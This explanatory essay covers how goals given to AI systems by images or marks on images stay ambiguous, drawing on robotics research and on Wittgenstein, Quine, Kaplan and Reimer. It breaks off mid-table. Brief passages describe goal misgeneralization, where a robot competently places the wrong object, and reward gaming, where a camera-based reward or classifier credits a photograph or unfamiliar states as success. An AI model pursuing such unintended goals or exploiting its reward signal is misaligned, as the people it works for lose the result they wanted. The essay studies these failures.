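# Ambiguity when AI goals are specified by pointing at images

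## What it means to give an AI a goal by marking an image

Goal specification by image means telling an AI system what to bring about by showing it a picture, instead of describing the result in words or programming a measure of success. The picture may be a photograph of the finished result, or a view of the scene on which a person has circled, masked or sketched something. Robots, game-playing agents and now ordinary software take instructions in this form. Dent (2026), in *Photoshop's new 'Markup' feature lets you draw on images*, reported on a tool in Adobe's image editor that lets users draw on a picture to show what they want. Android Central's *Google gives Gemini image markup tools to stop the app from guessing* covers a test of similar tools in Google's Gemini assistant, which takes circles, highlights and sketches as context for an analysis or an edit.

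Marking an image is appealing partly because it shows location precisely. *ROCKET-2* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an agent for the video game Minecraft, notes that language needs many prepositions to express where things are, and that the description can still be vague. But a picture fits many goals, and the system will pursue one of them.

### Three practices

One way to give an AI a goal is to show it a goal image, a photograph of the finished result that the person wants. Taking the photograph is easy if that result already exists, but usually it does not. *Goal representations for instruction following* (He and Myers, 2023) points out that producing a goal image would likely mean performing the task first. A goal image also includes whatever else was in view. *RoboCat* (2023) mentions that lighting and the positions of distractors (objects with no part in the task) may have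 nothing to do with the wanted behaviour. A photograph also omits things that matter. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) notes that if an object is out of view in the goal image, several placements of it are equally valid, and that a photograph is a poor way to ask for one object to be inside another.

A person can give an AI a goal by collecting many pictures and labeling each one as success or failure. A classifier, a network that estimates the probability that a new picture shows success, learns from these labels. Its output is the reward in reinforcement learning, in which the AI learns by trial and error to get a higher score. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, used this method to teach a robot arm to push a mug onto a coaster. They supplied 80 pictures of success, and during training a person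 judged whether 25 more images showed success. The pictures of failure came from the robot's own attempts. The trained arm succeeded in all ten test trials.

Singh and colleagues included another task, putting a book into any empty slot on a shelf, to show how a classifier differs from a goal image. A set of pictures with the book in different slots can represent "any empty slot", but a single photograph cannot. Pictures of failure also help define a goal, by showing what does not count as success. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained robots on assembly tasks such as seating a memory module in a computer board, with about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images per task. The failures included near misses, such as a module only partly inserted or touching the wrong slot, so that the classifier would not reward states that merely looked close to success.

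The remaining practice is to draw on a picture of the scene, producing a marked image. The picture usually shows the current scene, and the mark picks out something in it. *DeicticVLA* (Yanagida, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from showing a goal image, which depicts an end state, or a reference image, which depicts an object's appearance. A mark indicates a region in the current view. Marks in use include points, drawn curves and masks (see the short survey in *Continuous Conditioning of VLAs with Augmenting EMG and Visual Task Descriptors*, 2026). A mask assigns one to each chosen pixel and zero to the rest. In *MaskWAM* (2026), a click, a box or a coarse mask on the first video frame can identify the target when the scene contains duplicates that words would not distinguish.

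A picture of an object on its own belongs to none of these. *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection* (2025) compares a generic picture of the target object with a mask over that object in the camera's view. The generic picture shows what to look for, but not where it is or how the scene should end up.

### How a policy uses the picture

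A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in these systems a neural network. A goal-conditioned policy takes a description of the goal as an additional input, so that one network can serve many goals. With images as the description it can be written

π(a | o, o_g, m_g)

which is the probability of taking action a, given what the system sees now (o), the goal picture (o_g) and the mark (m_g). The notation follows Cai and colleagues, whose o_g is a view of the scene from the person's own camera angle and whose m_g is a mask over the target object. With an unmarked photograph of the result, m_g is blank and o_g shows the end state. Labelled pictures, as Singh and colleagues used them, do not enter the formula at all. They shape the reward during training, and the finished policy π(a | o) pursues that one task.

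Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, give a clear case of how a network can learn to use o_g. An encoder compresses the current image and the goal image into two short lists of numbers, z and z_g. The policy receives both lists and chooses an action. The reward is

r = −‖z − z_g‖

the negative of the distance between the lists, which reaches its maximum of zero when the two encodings match. Nair and colleagues avoided comparing raw pixels because similar arrangements of objects can produce very different pixels. But nobody tells the system which features of the photograph count. That depends on what the encoder happens to preserve. Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, describe the result in scenes with several objects: the reward favours moving all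 of them to their pictured positions at once, although people often want only part of the pictured state.

Training such a policy requires many examples of behaviour paired with the goal it achieved. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) get these examples from failed attempts. When an agent misses its goal, their method stores the episode a second time with the state the agent reached as the goal. They compare this to a hockey shot that passes to the right of the net, which would have scored had the net been further to the right. On a toy problem in which the agent must flip n bits to match a target, the standard learner succeeded with at most 13 bits, and with this relabelling it succeeded with up to 50. Myers and He applied the idea to 47,000 unannotated robot recordings, since any state along a recording can serve as a goal.

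The relabelled pairs contain no information about what anyone wanted. When a person did want something, the label is only a guess at what it was. Cai and colleagues built their training set from recordings of people playing Minecraft freely. Software finds the moment when a player interacts with an object, masks the object and tracks it backward through the recording. When the player only walks up to something, the labelling rule marks the object at the centre of the last frame as the goal. That is a sensible guess, though the player may have been heading for the thing beside it.

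### Counting the candidate goals

Researchers commonly define a goal as a set of acceptable states. Batra and colleagues specify the set with a list of predicates, conditions that a state either meets or fails, and count the task as done when the world's state meets them all. *Where do goals come from?* (2014) treats a goal as an equivalence set of world states, in which irrelevant variables may take any value. In *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024), a goal specification also maps to a set of goal states. The narrowest such set has one member, as in the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023), where the reward for goal-conditioned imitation equals 1 only if the next state is identical to the goal.

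A photograph of the result shows one acceptable state. Every set of states that contains it is therefore a candidate goal, meaning a goal that fits everything the person has shown so far.

Suppose someone gives a household robot a photograph with eight features: there is a mug, it is red, its handle points left, it stands on a coaster, it is at the table's centre, a spoon lies beside it, the lamp is on and the blind is down. If we treat each feature as holding or failing independently of the others (a red jug could replace the mug, for example), the scene has 2^8 = 256 possible states. The number of sets of states that include the pictured one is 2^255, roughly 6 followed by 76 zeros. Most of these sets are arbitrary groupings that no one would want as a goal, such as "exactly as pictured, or else no mug and the lamp off".

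A natural restriction is to consider only goals that either require or ignore each of the eight features. The photograph then fits 2^8 = 256 goals. One is the empty goal, which any state satisfies, and another requires all eight features. Exactly two features are required by 28 of the goals, including "a mug on a coaster", and exactly four by 70.

Reproducing the photographed scene exactly would satisfy all 256 interpretations, but the ambiguity does harm when an exact copy is impossible or has drawbacks. If the only clean mug is blue, a robot can finish the task if it ignores colour, but will fail or go looking for a red mug if it doesn't. If someone is asleep in the room, it matters whether the request included having the lamp on.

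According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), the most common form of relabelling relies on a function that maps each state to the unique goal which that state achieves. But the pictured state achieves 256 goals even under the restriction, so whoever writes the function chooses one of them. If the function returns the whole image, they have chosen the strictest goal.

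If the person now draws a ring around the mug, it could mean that the spoon, the lamp and the blind are irrelevant to the goal. That leaves five features, and so 2^5 = 32 candidate goals. If the ring also means that the goal requires a mug, 16 remain. But the ring alone doesn't establish either interpretation. It could just as well mark the one thing wrong in the photograph, a spot on the table or, in a photo editor, something to erase.

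Other ways to shorten the list of possible goals rely on their own assumptions. He and Myers match instructions to the pair of current image and goal image, since language often describes a change. Suppose everything starts as pictured, except that the mug is off its coaster, away from the centre and has its handle to the right. Three features differ, so 2^3 = 8 goals remain. The lamp is already on, so this reading leaves it out and doesn't settle whether the robot may switch it off. The framework in *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) also compares two scenes, from before and after a demonstration, and then asks the user to resolve ambiguities about what may vary.

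Even after the list of features is settled, the person may want the robot to produce what the picture shows, fetch it, keep it as it is, or avoid it. Producing a mug and fetching one can end in the same arrangement on the table. Keeping something as it is means the state must hold at every moment, not only the last. If the person wants the robot to avoid what is shown, the pictured state is unacceptable and the goal is not among the 256. Cai and colleagues handle part of this ambiguity with a separate input that encodes the type of interaction, such as use, break, approach or kill. Without it, the agent could not tell from a mask over a sheep whether to approach the animal or kill it.

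The role of a marked object is also ambiguous. In Yanagida and colleagues' scheme, a mask can cover the object to move, the place to put it, or a landmark. If the instruction is to put "the tea next to this" on a tray, the masked bottle is a landmark, and the robot should not move it. The network in *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) receives several masks in a fixed order and learns from demonstrations how to interpret each position.

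It is also unclear whether the person means the marked object or any object of that kind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises this problem with the example of a mouse running toward cheese, whose goal could be that piece, any piece, or relief from hunger. The general problem is how to distinguish a goal with n conditions from one with an additional condition. If every mug in the house is red, a robot looking for a mug behaves the same as one looking for a red mug.

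Finally, the goal might be the object itself or only its appearance. The reward used by Nair and colleagues depends only on the camera image, so a printed photograph of the mug that produced the same image would earn the same score as the mug. Singh and colleagues warn of a related failure in classifiers, where a policy can reach states unlike any in the training pictures and the classifier wrongly labels them as successes.

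### What decides among the candidates

A system that acts has in effect chosen some of the candidates and dropped others. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its examples equally well. One source is an encoder that preserves colour but blurs small shapes. Underspecification occurs when a training procedure can produce systems that do equally well in training but behave differently outside it. For example, two runs of the same procedure might produce one robot that follows colour and another that follows shape. Batra and colleagues also call a goal image "underspecified", but they mean that the picture leaves out information. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but was not the one intended. A robot trained where the mug was the only red object might, in a kitchen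 with a blue mug and a red bowl, skilfully place the bowl on the coaster instead of the mug.

There are three main views of what determines which goal a marked image specifies. The first, which comes from the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and W. V. Quine, is that pointing alone does not settle it. Wittgenstein made this point about ostensive definition, which means explaining a word by pointing at an example. Quine argued that all possible evidence about a speaker leaves several incompatible answers to what a word refers to, a thesis called the indeterminacy of reference. A rival view is that the intention of the person who made the mark fixes the goal, even if the system fails to recover it. The third view is that the learner's biases determine which goal it takes from the image.

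The views part on five questions, each open to evidence from robots, game agents or vision-language models, which are models trained on images and text together that can answer questions about pictures or act on them:

- Which visible features do trained agents take as the goal? Maze experiments and other cue-conflict tests bear on this, by separating features that always went together in training to see which one the learner follows.
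- Do drawn marks leave less open than photographs, given that robots have to learn how to read drawings?
- Does a mark pick out one object or a kind of object?
- Does the learner aim at the thing shown, or at the signal that reports it?
- Do more examples, questions to the user or stated reasons remove the ambiguity?

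## Wittgenstein and Quine on what pointing leaves open

The view that pointing alone cannot fix a goal comes from two philosophers who were writing about words. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), an Austrian who taught at Cambridge, asked how a learner can get a word's meaning from someone pointing at a thing. W. V. Quine (1908–2000), an American logician at Harvard, asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language by watching its speakers. A robot given a photograph with a ring around a mug has a similar problem, because it sees one case and must act in others. But Wittgenstein and Quine disagreed about how much pointing leaves open, and some of the ambiguities they describe would never affect what a robot does.

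### A pencil, a banjo and a red flower

Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to students in 1933–34, contains an early version of the problem. Someone points to a pencil and says "this is tove", using a made-up word. The hearer could take "tove" to mean pencil, round, wood, one or hard. One might object that these are all translations into words the hearer already has, so the ambiguity arises only for people who already speak a language.

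Wittgenstein judges how a hearer has understood a word by what the hearer does next. Suppose someone sees a banjo for the first time and hears "this is a banjo". The word "guitar" may come to mind, or an image, or nothing at all. If the person is then asked to pick a banjo from a collection of instruments and does so, we say they interpreted the word correctly. If they pick some other instrument with strings, we say they took "banjo" to mean "string instrument". No act of interpreting need have come before the choice, though we are inclined to assume that one did. The same test works on a machine, because it requires only a choice among objects.

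In the notes, Wittgenstein also considers how someone obeys a request to fetch a red flower from a meadow. People usually just look around and pick one. He accepts that someone could carry a red image in mind and compare the flowers with it, but a paper chart of colour samples would do the same job. If the order were "imagine a red patch", nobody would think they had to imagine another red patch first as a pattern.

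A robot with a goal image carries a sample, but having the sample doesn't determine how the robot should use it. The sample could be a standard for colour, shape or position.

### Augustine's picture of learning

*Philosophical Investigations* (Wittgenstein, 1953) opens with a passage from Augustine's *Confessions*. Augustine recalls how his elders named an object and moved towards it, and how he grasped from their faces, eyes and gestures that the sound was the object's name. Wittgenstein finds in this a general picture of language, in which every word has a meaning and the meaning is the object the word stands for. This picture suits "table" and "bread" fairly well, but it doesn't suit "five", because there is no object to point at. In Wittgenstein's counterexample, a shopkeeper is given a slip marked "five red apples". He opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a colour chart,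 then counts to five and takes out an apple at each number.

In another of the book's examples, a builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam" and an assistant brings that kind of stone. Children learn this language partly by having a teacher point at a stone and say its name. Wittgenstein calls this "ostensive teaching" rather than "ostensive definition", because the child cannot yet ask what anything is called. He says the pointing helps only together with a particular training, and that with different training the same pointing would have led to a quite different understanding. He compares it to connecting a rod to a lever, which sets up a brake only if the rest of the mechanism is in place.

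A goal-conditioned policy learns much as the builder's pupil does. Engineers train the network on pictures paired with actions, without explaining what the goal picture is for. If they had used different pairs, the network would have responded differently to the same picture.

### What the hearer must already know

The main discussion of ostensive definition, in §§26–36, begins with someone who points to two nuts and says "that is called 'two'". Wittgenstein calls this definition perfectly exact, but notes that the hearer may think "two" is the name of this group of nuts. Conversely, if the speaker wants to name the group, the hearer may take the name for a number. If the speaker points to a person and gives a name, the hearer might take it as a word for a colour, a race or a point of the compass. Wittgenstein concludes that an ostensive definition "can be variously interpreted in every case".

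Adding a word can help the hearer see what kind of word is being defined, as "number" does in "This number is called 'two'", or "colour" and "length" do in other cases. The hearer then has to understand "number", and explaining that word with other words must stop somewhere. This does not alarm Wittgenstein. Whether the speaker needs the extra word depends on the circumstances and on the hearer, who may well take the definition as intended without it.

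Wittgenstein holds that pointing explains a word once the hearer knows the word's role. Someone who knows that "sepia" is a colour word can learn it from a sample. In chess, a person can learn the use of a piece from "this is the king" only if they already know the rules, or have at least picked up enough board games by watching. According to Wittgenstein, Augustine described the child as if it were a traveller in a foreign country who already has a language, but not this one.

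In a note printed beside these remarks, Wittgenstein asks whether one could define "red" by pointing at something that isn't red. He compares this to explaining "modest" by pointing at an arrogant man and saying that he is not modest. Wittgenstein grants that a learner could misunderstand this, but he doesn't count that against the method, because a learner can misunderstand any definition. The same applies to pictures of failure, such as those Johannsmeier and Narang used. Pictures of half-inserted memory modules can teach a robot to insert modules fully, but they could also teach it to avoid whatever else the pictures have in common, such as a camera angle.

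### Pointing at the shape and pointing at the colour

Wittgenstein answers the objection that a hearer doesn't need to know much about language, and only has to guess whether the speaker is pointing to the shape, the colour or the number. He asks the reader to point to a piece of paper, then to its shape, its colour and its number, and to explain how they did it.

People tend to reply that they meant, or concentrated on, something different each time. Wittgenstein asks how they did that, and lists some examples. A person attending to the colour of a vase may hold up a hand to hide its outline, or stare and try to remember where they saw that blue before. A person attending to its shape may trace it, or squint so that the colour blurs. But none of these is present every time, and none is enough by itself. Suppose a teacher always follows the outline of a round object with their eyes when pointing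 to it and saying "that is called a 'circle'". A pupil could see the eye movements, and even share the teacher's feelings, but still take the word differently, which would show when someone asked the pupil to point to a circle.

Whether it is right to say that someone pointed to the shape depends on the circumstances, including what happened before and after the pointing. Wittgenstein thinks that we invent a mental act of pointing to the shape because we can find no single bodily one. Philosophers who hold that intention fixes the reference reject this diagnosis, though they have had to deal with awkward cases, such as David Kaplan's example of a speaker who points at the wrong picture by mistake.

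Wittgenstein observed that we learn to point to one object rather than another, such as the chair rather than the table, in a different way from how we learn to point to a colour rather than a shape. The same difference applies to drawn marks. A ring on a photograph works well for picking out the mug rather than the spoon, but no way of drawing the ring can make it pick out the mug's colour.

### A boxer and an old man on a hill

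Wittgenstein has two short remarks on pictures that apply to goal images even better than his remarks on pointing. In a note printed near §22, he imagines a picture of a boxer in a particular stance. People could use the same picture to tell someone how to stand, how not to stand, or how a particular man once stood in a certain place. He suggests calling the picture a "proposition-radical", borrowing from chemistry, where a radical is a group of atoms that can enter various compounds.

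A viewer couldn't learn from a sharper photograph of the boxer whether to copy him, just as a robot couldn't learn from a sharper photograph of a mug on a coaster whether to produce that arrangement or prevent it. Something outside the picture has to settle the question, whether a word, the setting or the robot's training. In most of the systems described above, it is the training. Nair and colleagues, for example, rewarded their robot for matching the goal image, so it tries to reproduce whatever a photograph shows.

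The other picture, in a note to §139, shows an old man walking up a steep path, leaning on a stick. Wittgenstein points out that it would look the same if the man were slipping downhill in that posture, and says a Martian might describe it that way. Here the viewer may be unsure what is happening in the scene, whereas with the boxer the doubt is about what to do with the picture.

This matters for a robot when the person cares about a change and the photograph shows only one moment of it. A picture of a half-open drawer could come from someone who wants the drawer opened or someone who wants it closed. If the goal is a set of acceptable states, as researchers commonly define it, the robot will leave the drawer half open and treat the task as done, though neither person wanted that.

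In a longer discussion (§§139–141), Wittgenstein explains why it is so easy to overlook other uses of a picture. Suppose a drawing of a cube comes to mind when someone hears the word "cube". The drawing seems not to fit a triangular prism, but one can think of a method of projection, a rule for matching drawings to solid objects, under which it does. Adding the lines of projection to the drawing doesn't settle its use, since people could apply the new drawing in more than one way too. Wittgenstein says we believed the picture forced a use on us because only one use had occurred to us. In §74 he says that a person who sees the drawing as a flat figure, made of a square and two rhombi, may carry out the order "Bring me something like this" differently from someone who sees it as a solid cube.

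The marks people draw on pictures are ambiguous in the same way. A line around an area may be there to keep people in or out, to show where someone's property ends, or to be jumped over in a game (§499). A walker can't tell from a sign-post alone whether to go in the direction of its finger or the opposite way (§85). Wittgenstein also imagines a person who naturally responds to a pointing hand by looking along the line from fingertip to wrist (§185).

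### Custom and training

If every sign needed an interpretation, that interpretation would be another sign, which people could also interpret in various ways. Wittgenstein concludes that interpretations alone do not determine meaning (§198). People go by a sign-post because they have been trained in how to react to it and because there is a regular, customary use of sign-posts. He says there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that this grasp shows in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases (§201).

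Wittgenstein doesn't think that people are usually in doubt about what someone is pointing at. We can imagine a man who checks for an abyss behind his front door every time he opens it, but that doesn't give the rest of us a reason to check (§84). An explanation has to remove the misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one we could imagine. A sign-post "sometimes leaves room for doubt and sometimes not", and whether it does in a given case is an empirical matter.

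That answer relies on people reacting to training in similar ways, and Wittgenstein knew that they might not. In §185 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write number series and tests the pupil up to 1000. When the teacher says to keep adding 2 past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, and the pupil sincerely replies that this was going on in the same way. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 fitted both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and so on". In machine learning terms, this is goal misgeneralization or something very close to it.

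Human teachers seldom meet such a pupil, but engineers may meet such a network, because a network did not grow up among people who point at things. Its training may have included a great deal of human pointing or almost none. Wittgenstein's reason for confidence about people therefore does not apply to all machines, and each system needs testing.

### Gavagai

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist trying to translate a language that no outsider has ever translated, with no interpreters or related languages to help. The linguist can observe only what affects the speakers' senses and how they behave. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit", or "Lo, a rabbit", as a first guess.

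To check the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and see whether the speaker agrees. The linguist therefore needs to know which responses mean yes and no, and gestures can mislead. Suppose the speakers answer with either "Evet" or "Yok". If the linguist repeats the speakers' own statements back to them, the response they usually give is probably "yes".

Quine then defines stimulus meaning, the most that such questioning could establish. For one speaker at one time, a sentence's stimulus meaning consists of two classes of sensory stimulations, those that would prompt the speaker to agree with the sentence and those that would prompt the speaker to disagree. A stimulation belongs to the first class if the speaker would say no when asked after some other stimulation, then yes when asked again after this one. This test leaves out sentences that the speaker would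 have agreed with anyway. Quine insists that the definition concerns stimulations and not rabbits, since a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

The speakers may know of a local fly that accompanies rabbits, and say yes to "Gavagai?" when they see the fly above a vague movement in the grass. Quine sees no clear test for separating what they know about the word from what they know about rabbits. But he supposes that the linguist succeeds, and that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" turn out to have the same stimulus meaning.

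This matches the two as whole sentences. It doesn't tell the linguist which things the word "gavagai" is true of. Quine lists several possibilities besides rabbits:

- rabbit stages, which are brief temporal segments of a rabbit's life
- undetached parts of rabbits, such as an ear still on the animal
- the fusion of all rabbits, a single scattered object made up of every rabbit there is
- rabbithood, the universal that recurs wherever there is a rabbit

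Speakers would say "Gavagai" in the same circumstances whichever of these the word applied to. Pointing again doesn't settle which it is, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it, a part of it, a portion of the fusion of all rabbits, and a place where rabbithood appears. Pointing to only the rabbit's ear doesn't help, since that also points to the rabbit and all the rest.

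The obvious next step is to ask questions about sameness and number. The linguist could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask "Is this the same gavagai as that?" If the answer is yes, "gavagai" can hardly mean an undetached part, since the ear and the foot are different parts. But to ask the question, the linguist must already have decided which native expression means "is the same as". A different decision about that expression yields a different result from the same answer:

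| "Gavagai" translated as | The native expression for sameness translated as | The question about ear and foot | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | Is this the same rabbit as that? | Yes |
| undetached rabbit part | belongs to the same animal as | Does this part belong to the same animal as that one? | Yes |
| rabbit stage | is a stage of the same animal as | Is this a stage of the same animal as that one? | Yes |

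If the linguist asks "Do we have here one gavagai or two?", the same problem arises with the words for number and the plural. Quine calls the linguist's decisions about individual words and constructions analytical hypotheses. He argues that two complete sets of them could fit everything the speakers would ever be disposed to say, yet give incompatible translations of countless sentences. In practice linguists would choose "rabbit", reasoning that a short word more likely names a conspicuous whole than a part of one. Quine regards this as a rule that the linguist brings to the translation. Others have since argued that learners favour such natural categories for good reason.

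### Pointing at a gauge

In "Ontological Relativity", a lecture published in 1968, Quine added that pointing can be direct or deferred. He calls the place where a line from the pointing finger first meets an opaque surface the ostended point. Pointing is direct when the word being explained is true of something that contains this point. It is deferred when someone points at one thing to indicate another, such as at a petrol gauge to show that there is petrol in the tank. Pointing at grass to explain "green" is direct if "green" describes green things, and deferred if it names the colour itself, because a colour in the abstract contains no points.

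Deferral can take more than one step. Logicians sometimes assign a number to each letter. If the Greek letter alpha is assigned 7, someone using this scheme may point to a written alpha and say "seven". The hearer then has to get from the ink to the letter, and from the letter to the number.

By Quine's definition, every mark on a photograph is deferred ostension, because the line from the finger meets a screen or a sheet of paper at a point that is not part of the mug. To get from the marked pixels to the mug, the system must rely on a correspondence between regions of the picture and things in the room. With a photo editor, the person may want only the pixels changed, as when they ask to brighten the mug. When someone marks a fuel gauge on a photograph of a dashboard and asks for it to be at full, they presumably want the tank filled, although turning the needle by hand would also make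 the marked gauge read full.

The same lecture discusses Wittgenstein's example of sepia. Quine thought that a learner could get this word by ordinary conditioning, without being told that it is a colour. The learner might need many samples to rule out guesses based on shape or material, but would eventually succeed. "Rabbit" is different because using it requires knowing where one rabbit ends and another begins, and no amount of pointing can teach that on its own.

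### Is there anything further to get right?

Both philosophers reject the idea that an inner mental object settles what a word means. Wittgenstein thinks the shared practice of using the word is enough, and that it is a confusion to look for something more behind it. Quine agrees that practice lets people communicate, but he holds that even complete knowledge of it would not rule out rival translations. He accepts that a guess that "Gavagai" as a sentence matches "Rabbit" may be right or wrong, but says that the choice between rabbits and rabbit stages is not even "an objective matter to be right or wrong about".

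For Quine, even someone who grew up with both languages can't settle which translation is correct. He grants that such a person may have a fixed way of matching sentences, and that it may be somewhere in their nervous system. But another bilingual could match the sentences differently and still speak each language in just the same way. The two would differ only in how they translated.

The argument's weakest point is that nobody had produced a complete rival translation. Quine admits that making one would mean translating the whole language again, and he asks the reader to consider what kind of evidence there could be. Dolan (1967) objected that Quine's criteria leave out much of the information relevant to judging a translation, so the indeterminacy does not follow from them. Becker's *The Themes of Quine's Philosophy* also tries to refute the thesis, using only premises that a follower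 of Quine could accept.

Gareth Evans attacked the rival translations more directly in his 1975 article "Identity and Predication". In outline, he argued from how speakers combine "gavagai" with other words. Suppose they have a word we translate as "white", and they see a brown rabbit with one white foot. The foot is a white, undetached rabbit part, so if "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", they should agree that there is a white gavagai here. But they agree only when the whole animal is white. A defender of Quine can retranslate "white" as "part of a white animal", but the same speakers also talk of white huts and white clouds, so the translation of "white" has to change with the noun beside it. Evans thought that facts like these show which objects a word picks out, because speakers apply their predicates to whole rabbits and respect where each animal begins and ends.

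Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, counts Evans's argument and a later one by Jerry Fodor among the proposed counterexamples to Quine, and notes that others, including Crispin Wright, have suggested patches. The dispute therefore continued after Evans, but his argument does establish that changing the meaning of one noun requires consistent changes to adjectives, numbers and the word for sameness throughout the language. These changes are a serious burden for a translator, and they also matter for machines.

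### Which readings change what a machine does

If exactly the same acts would achieve two goals in every situation, it makes no difference to anyone which goal the machine has. If the acts differ in even one situation, the ambiguity can do harm there.

Wittgenstein's piece of paper is an easy case because a test with the right objects can reveal which feature a robot follows. Suppose the paper is a red triangle, and someone points to it and tells a robot to bring another from a box. If the box contains a red square and a white triangle, a robot that follows colour brings the square and one that follows shape brings the triangle. If the box contains only red triangles, both robots bring the same thing and their owner can't tell them apart. The two readings of the boxer's stance lead to different acts in almost any situation, since no one can stand that way and avoid it at the same time.

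In Quine's rabbit example, by contrast, different readings of "rabbit" lead to the same action for some requests, but not all. A robot told to fetch an undetached rabbit part has to bring the whole rabbit, because a foot brought alone would be detached. Fetching a rabbit stage also means fetching a rabbit. The table shows what would satisfy four requests if the reading of "rabbit" changed and every other word kept its ordinary meaning.

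| "Rabbit" read as | Bring one | Bring two | Bring a white one | Erase one from this photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole rabbit | any rabbit | two rabbits | a white rabbit | erase the animal |
| undetached rabbit part | any rabbit | one rabbit, which has two ears | a brown rabbit with a white foot would do | erasing an ear would do |
| rabbit stage | any rabbit | one rabbit that stays for two moments | a rabbit that is white at the time | erase the animal |

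The fusion of all rabbits creates an even worse problem. A robot asked to fetch it would have to collect every rabbit in the world, unless "fetch" now means "fetch a portion of".

These differences disappear if the robot adjusts its other words as Quine described, so that "two" counts animals and "white" applies to the animal as a whole. A robot with all of these adjustments would always do exactly what its owner asked. No experiment on its behaviour could show that it had the strange reading, and the owner would have no reason to care. A robot with only some of them might learn "rabbit" from scenes with a single rabbit and "two" from scenes with cups, behave perfectly on both, and still bring one rabbit the first time someone asks for two.

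Engineers can also look inside a network, which Quine's linguist could not do with a speaker. Inspection may help them predict what a network will do in untested situations, and so find harmful differences. But if two networks would act alike in every situation, Quine's reply about the bilingual applies to them too. Inspection might show that each network connects the picture to the act in its own way, but it would give the owner no reason to prefer one.

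## The view that the intention behind the mark fixes the goal

A ring drawn around a mug in an image fits many goals, but the person who drew it usually had one in mind. Many philosophers of language hold that a pointing gesture picks out whatever the person meant to pick out. If the same is true of marked images, the maker's intention determines which candidate goal is correct, and the learner's task is to infer that intention. The hard cases are those in which someone marks something other than what they meant to mark, and philosophers have argued about one such case since 1970.

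### Carnap and Agnew

David Kaplan, an American philosopher of language, imagined a case of mistaken pointing in "Dthat", a paper he read in 1970 and published in 1978. A picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has long hung on the wall behind him, but someone has replaced it, without his knowledge, with a picture of Spiro Agnew, then vice president of the United States. Without turning round, Kaplan points to the spot and says that this is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. His early answer was that the gesture determines which picture he referred to, so he had said something false about Agnew's picture, even though he meant Carnap's.

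He still thought that intention could select what a speaker refers to, but only from among the things the gesture points at. When he points at his son, he is, strictly speaking, also pointing at the boy's book, jacket, skin and heart, and at a dog standing behind him. If he says "I love that", the statement is about his son, because he intended his son, and it isn't false just because he doesn't love the jacket.

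*Demonstratives* (Kaplan, 1977) gives a theory of words like "this" and "that". In this theory, a demonstration presents whatever has a certain appearance from a particular place at a particular time. Kaplan described an appearance as something like a picture with a little arrow on it, which is very nearly a marked image. But a photograph can be used away from where it was taken, and Kaplan noted that the same demonstration in another location may present a different thing, such as a twin. If someone marks a mug in a photograph of the kitchen and the robot is in the office, where there is an identical mug, the marked photograph matches both mugs.

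Kaplan later changed his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*, he wrote in 1989 that the speaker's "directing intention" fixes what the words refer to. This is the intention to point at a perceived object on which the speaker has focused. On this view, the gesture only makes the intention visible, which helps the audience as speaking slowly and loudly would.

### Reimer's keys and Reimer's dog

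Reimer (1991), in *Demonstratives, Demonstrations, and Demonstrata*, argued that Kaplan's earlier account was closer to the truth than his later one. In one of her cases, she goes back to a shared office for her keys and sees them on the desk next to her officemate's. She reaches for her own, says "These are mine", and grabs the wrong set. Her attention and intention were on her own keys, so by Kaplan's later account she has said something true. Yet her officemate can properly tell her that she is wrong.

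In another case, she wants to tell a companion which of several dogs in a park is hers. She says "That dog is Fido", but sudden paralysis stops her hand and eyes before she can indicate any dog. She has the directing intention, but Reimer thinks the words refer to no dog, just as "the dog I'm pointing to" would refer to none. She adds that the Carnap case is awkward for the later account too. Kaplan was looking at neither picture, so he had no directing intention as he defined it, yet his words still seem to be about Agnew's picture.

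She proposed instead that such words refer to the object the speaker actually demonstrates. Demonstrating something means succeeding in indicating it, not merely gesturing in its direction. A speaker who points at Fido also gestures at his coat, but the intention and the gesture together make the dog the thing demonstrated.

If the gesture overrode Kaplan's intention, something else must explain why he referred to the picture of Agnew and not to its frame or the glass over it. In *Three Views of Demonstrative Reference*, Reimer (1992) answered that Kaplan had two intentions. His primary intention was to indicate Carnap's picture. That intention, combined with his mistaken belief that Carnap's picture was where he was pointing, gave him a secondary intention to indicate the picture in that direction. The secondary intention rules out the frame and the glass, and Agnew's picture satisfies it.

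### A ring around the sugar bowl

Suppose a person wants a robot to fetch a mug, and has a photograph of a table with the mug and a sugar bowl on it. They try to circle the mug, but the pen slips and they circle the sugar bowl instead, then send the picture without noticing. This case resembles Reimer's keys example more than Kaplan's wall example, since the person can see both objects and makes the mistake with their hand.

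Howard Wettstein held that what a speaker refers to depends on the cues that a competent and attentive listener would take the speaker to be using, including the rest of the sentence as well as the gesture. For Jeffrey King, the referent must be an object that the speaker intends and that an attentive listener would also take the speaker to intend.

| Account | What fixes the object | What the slipped ring picks out |
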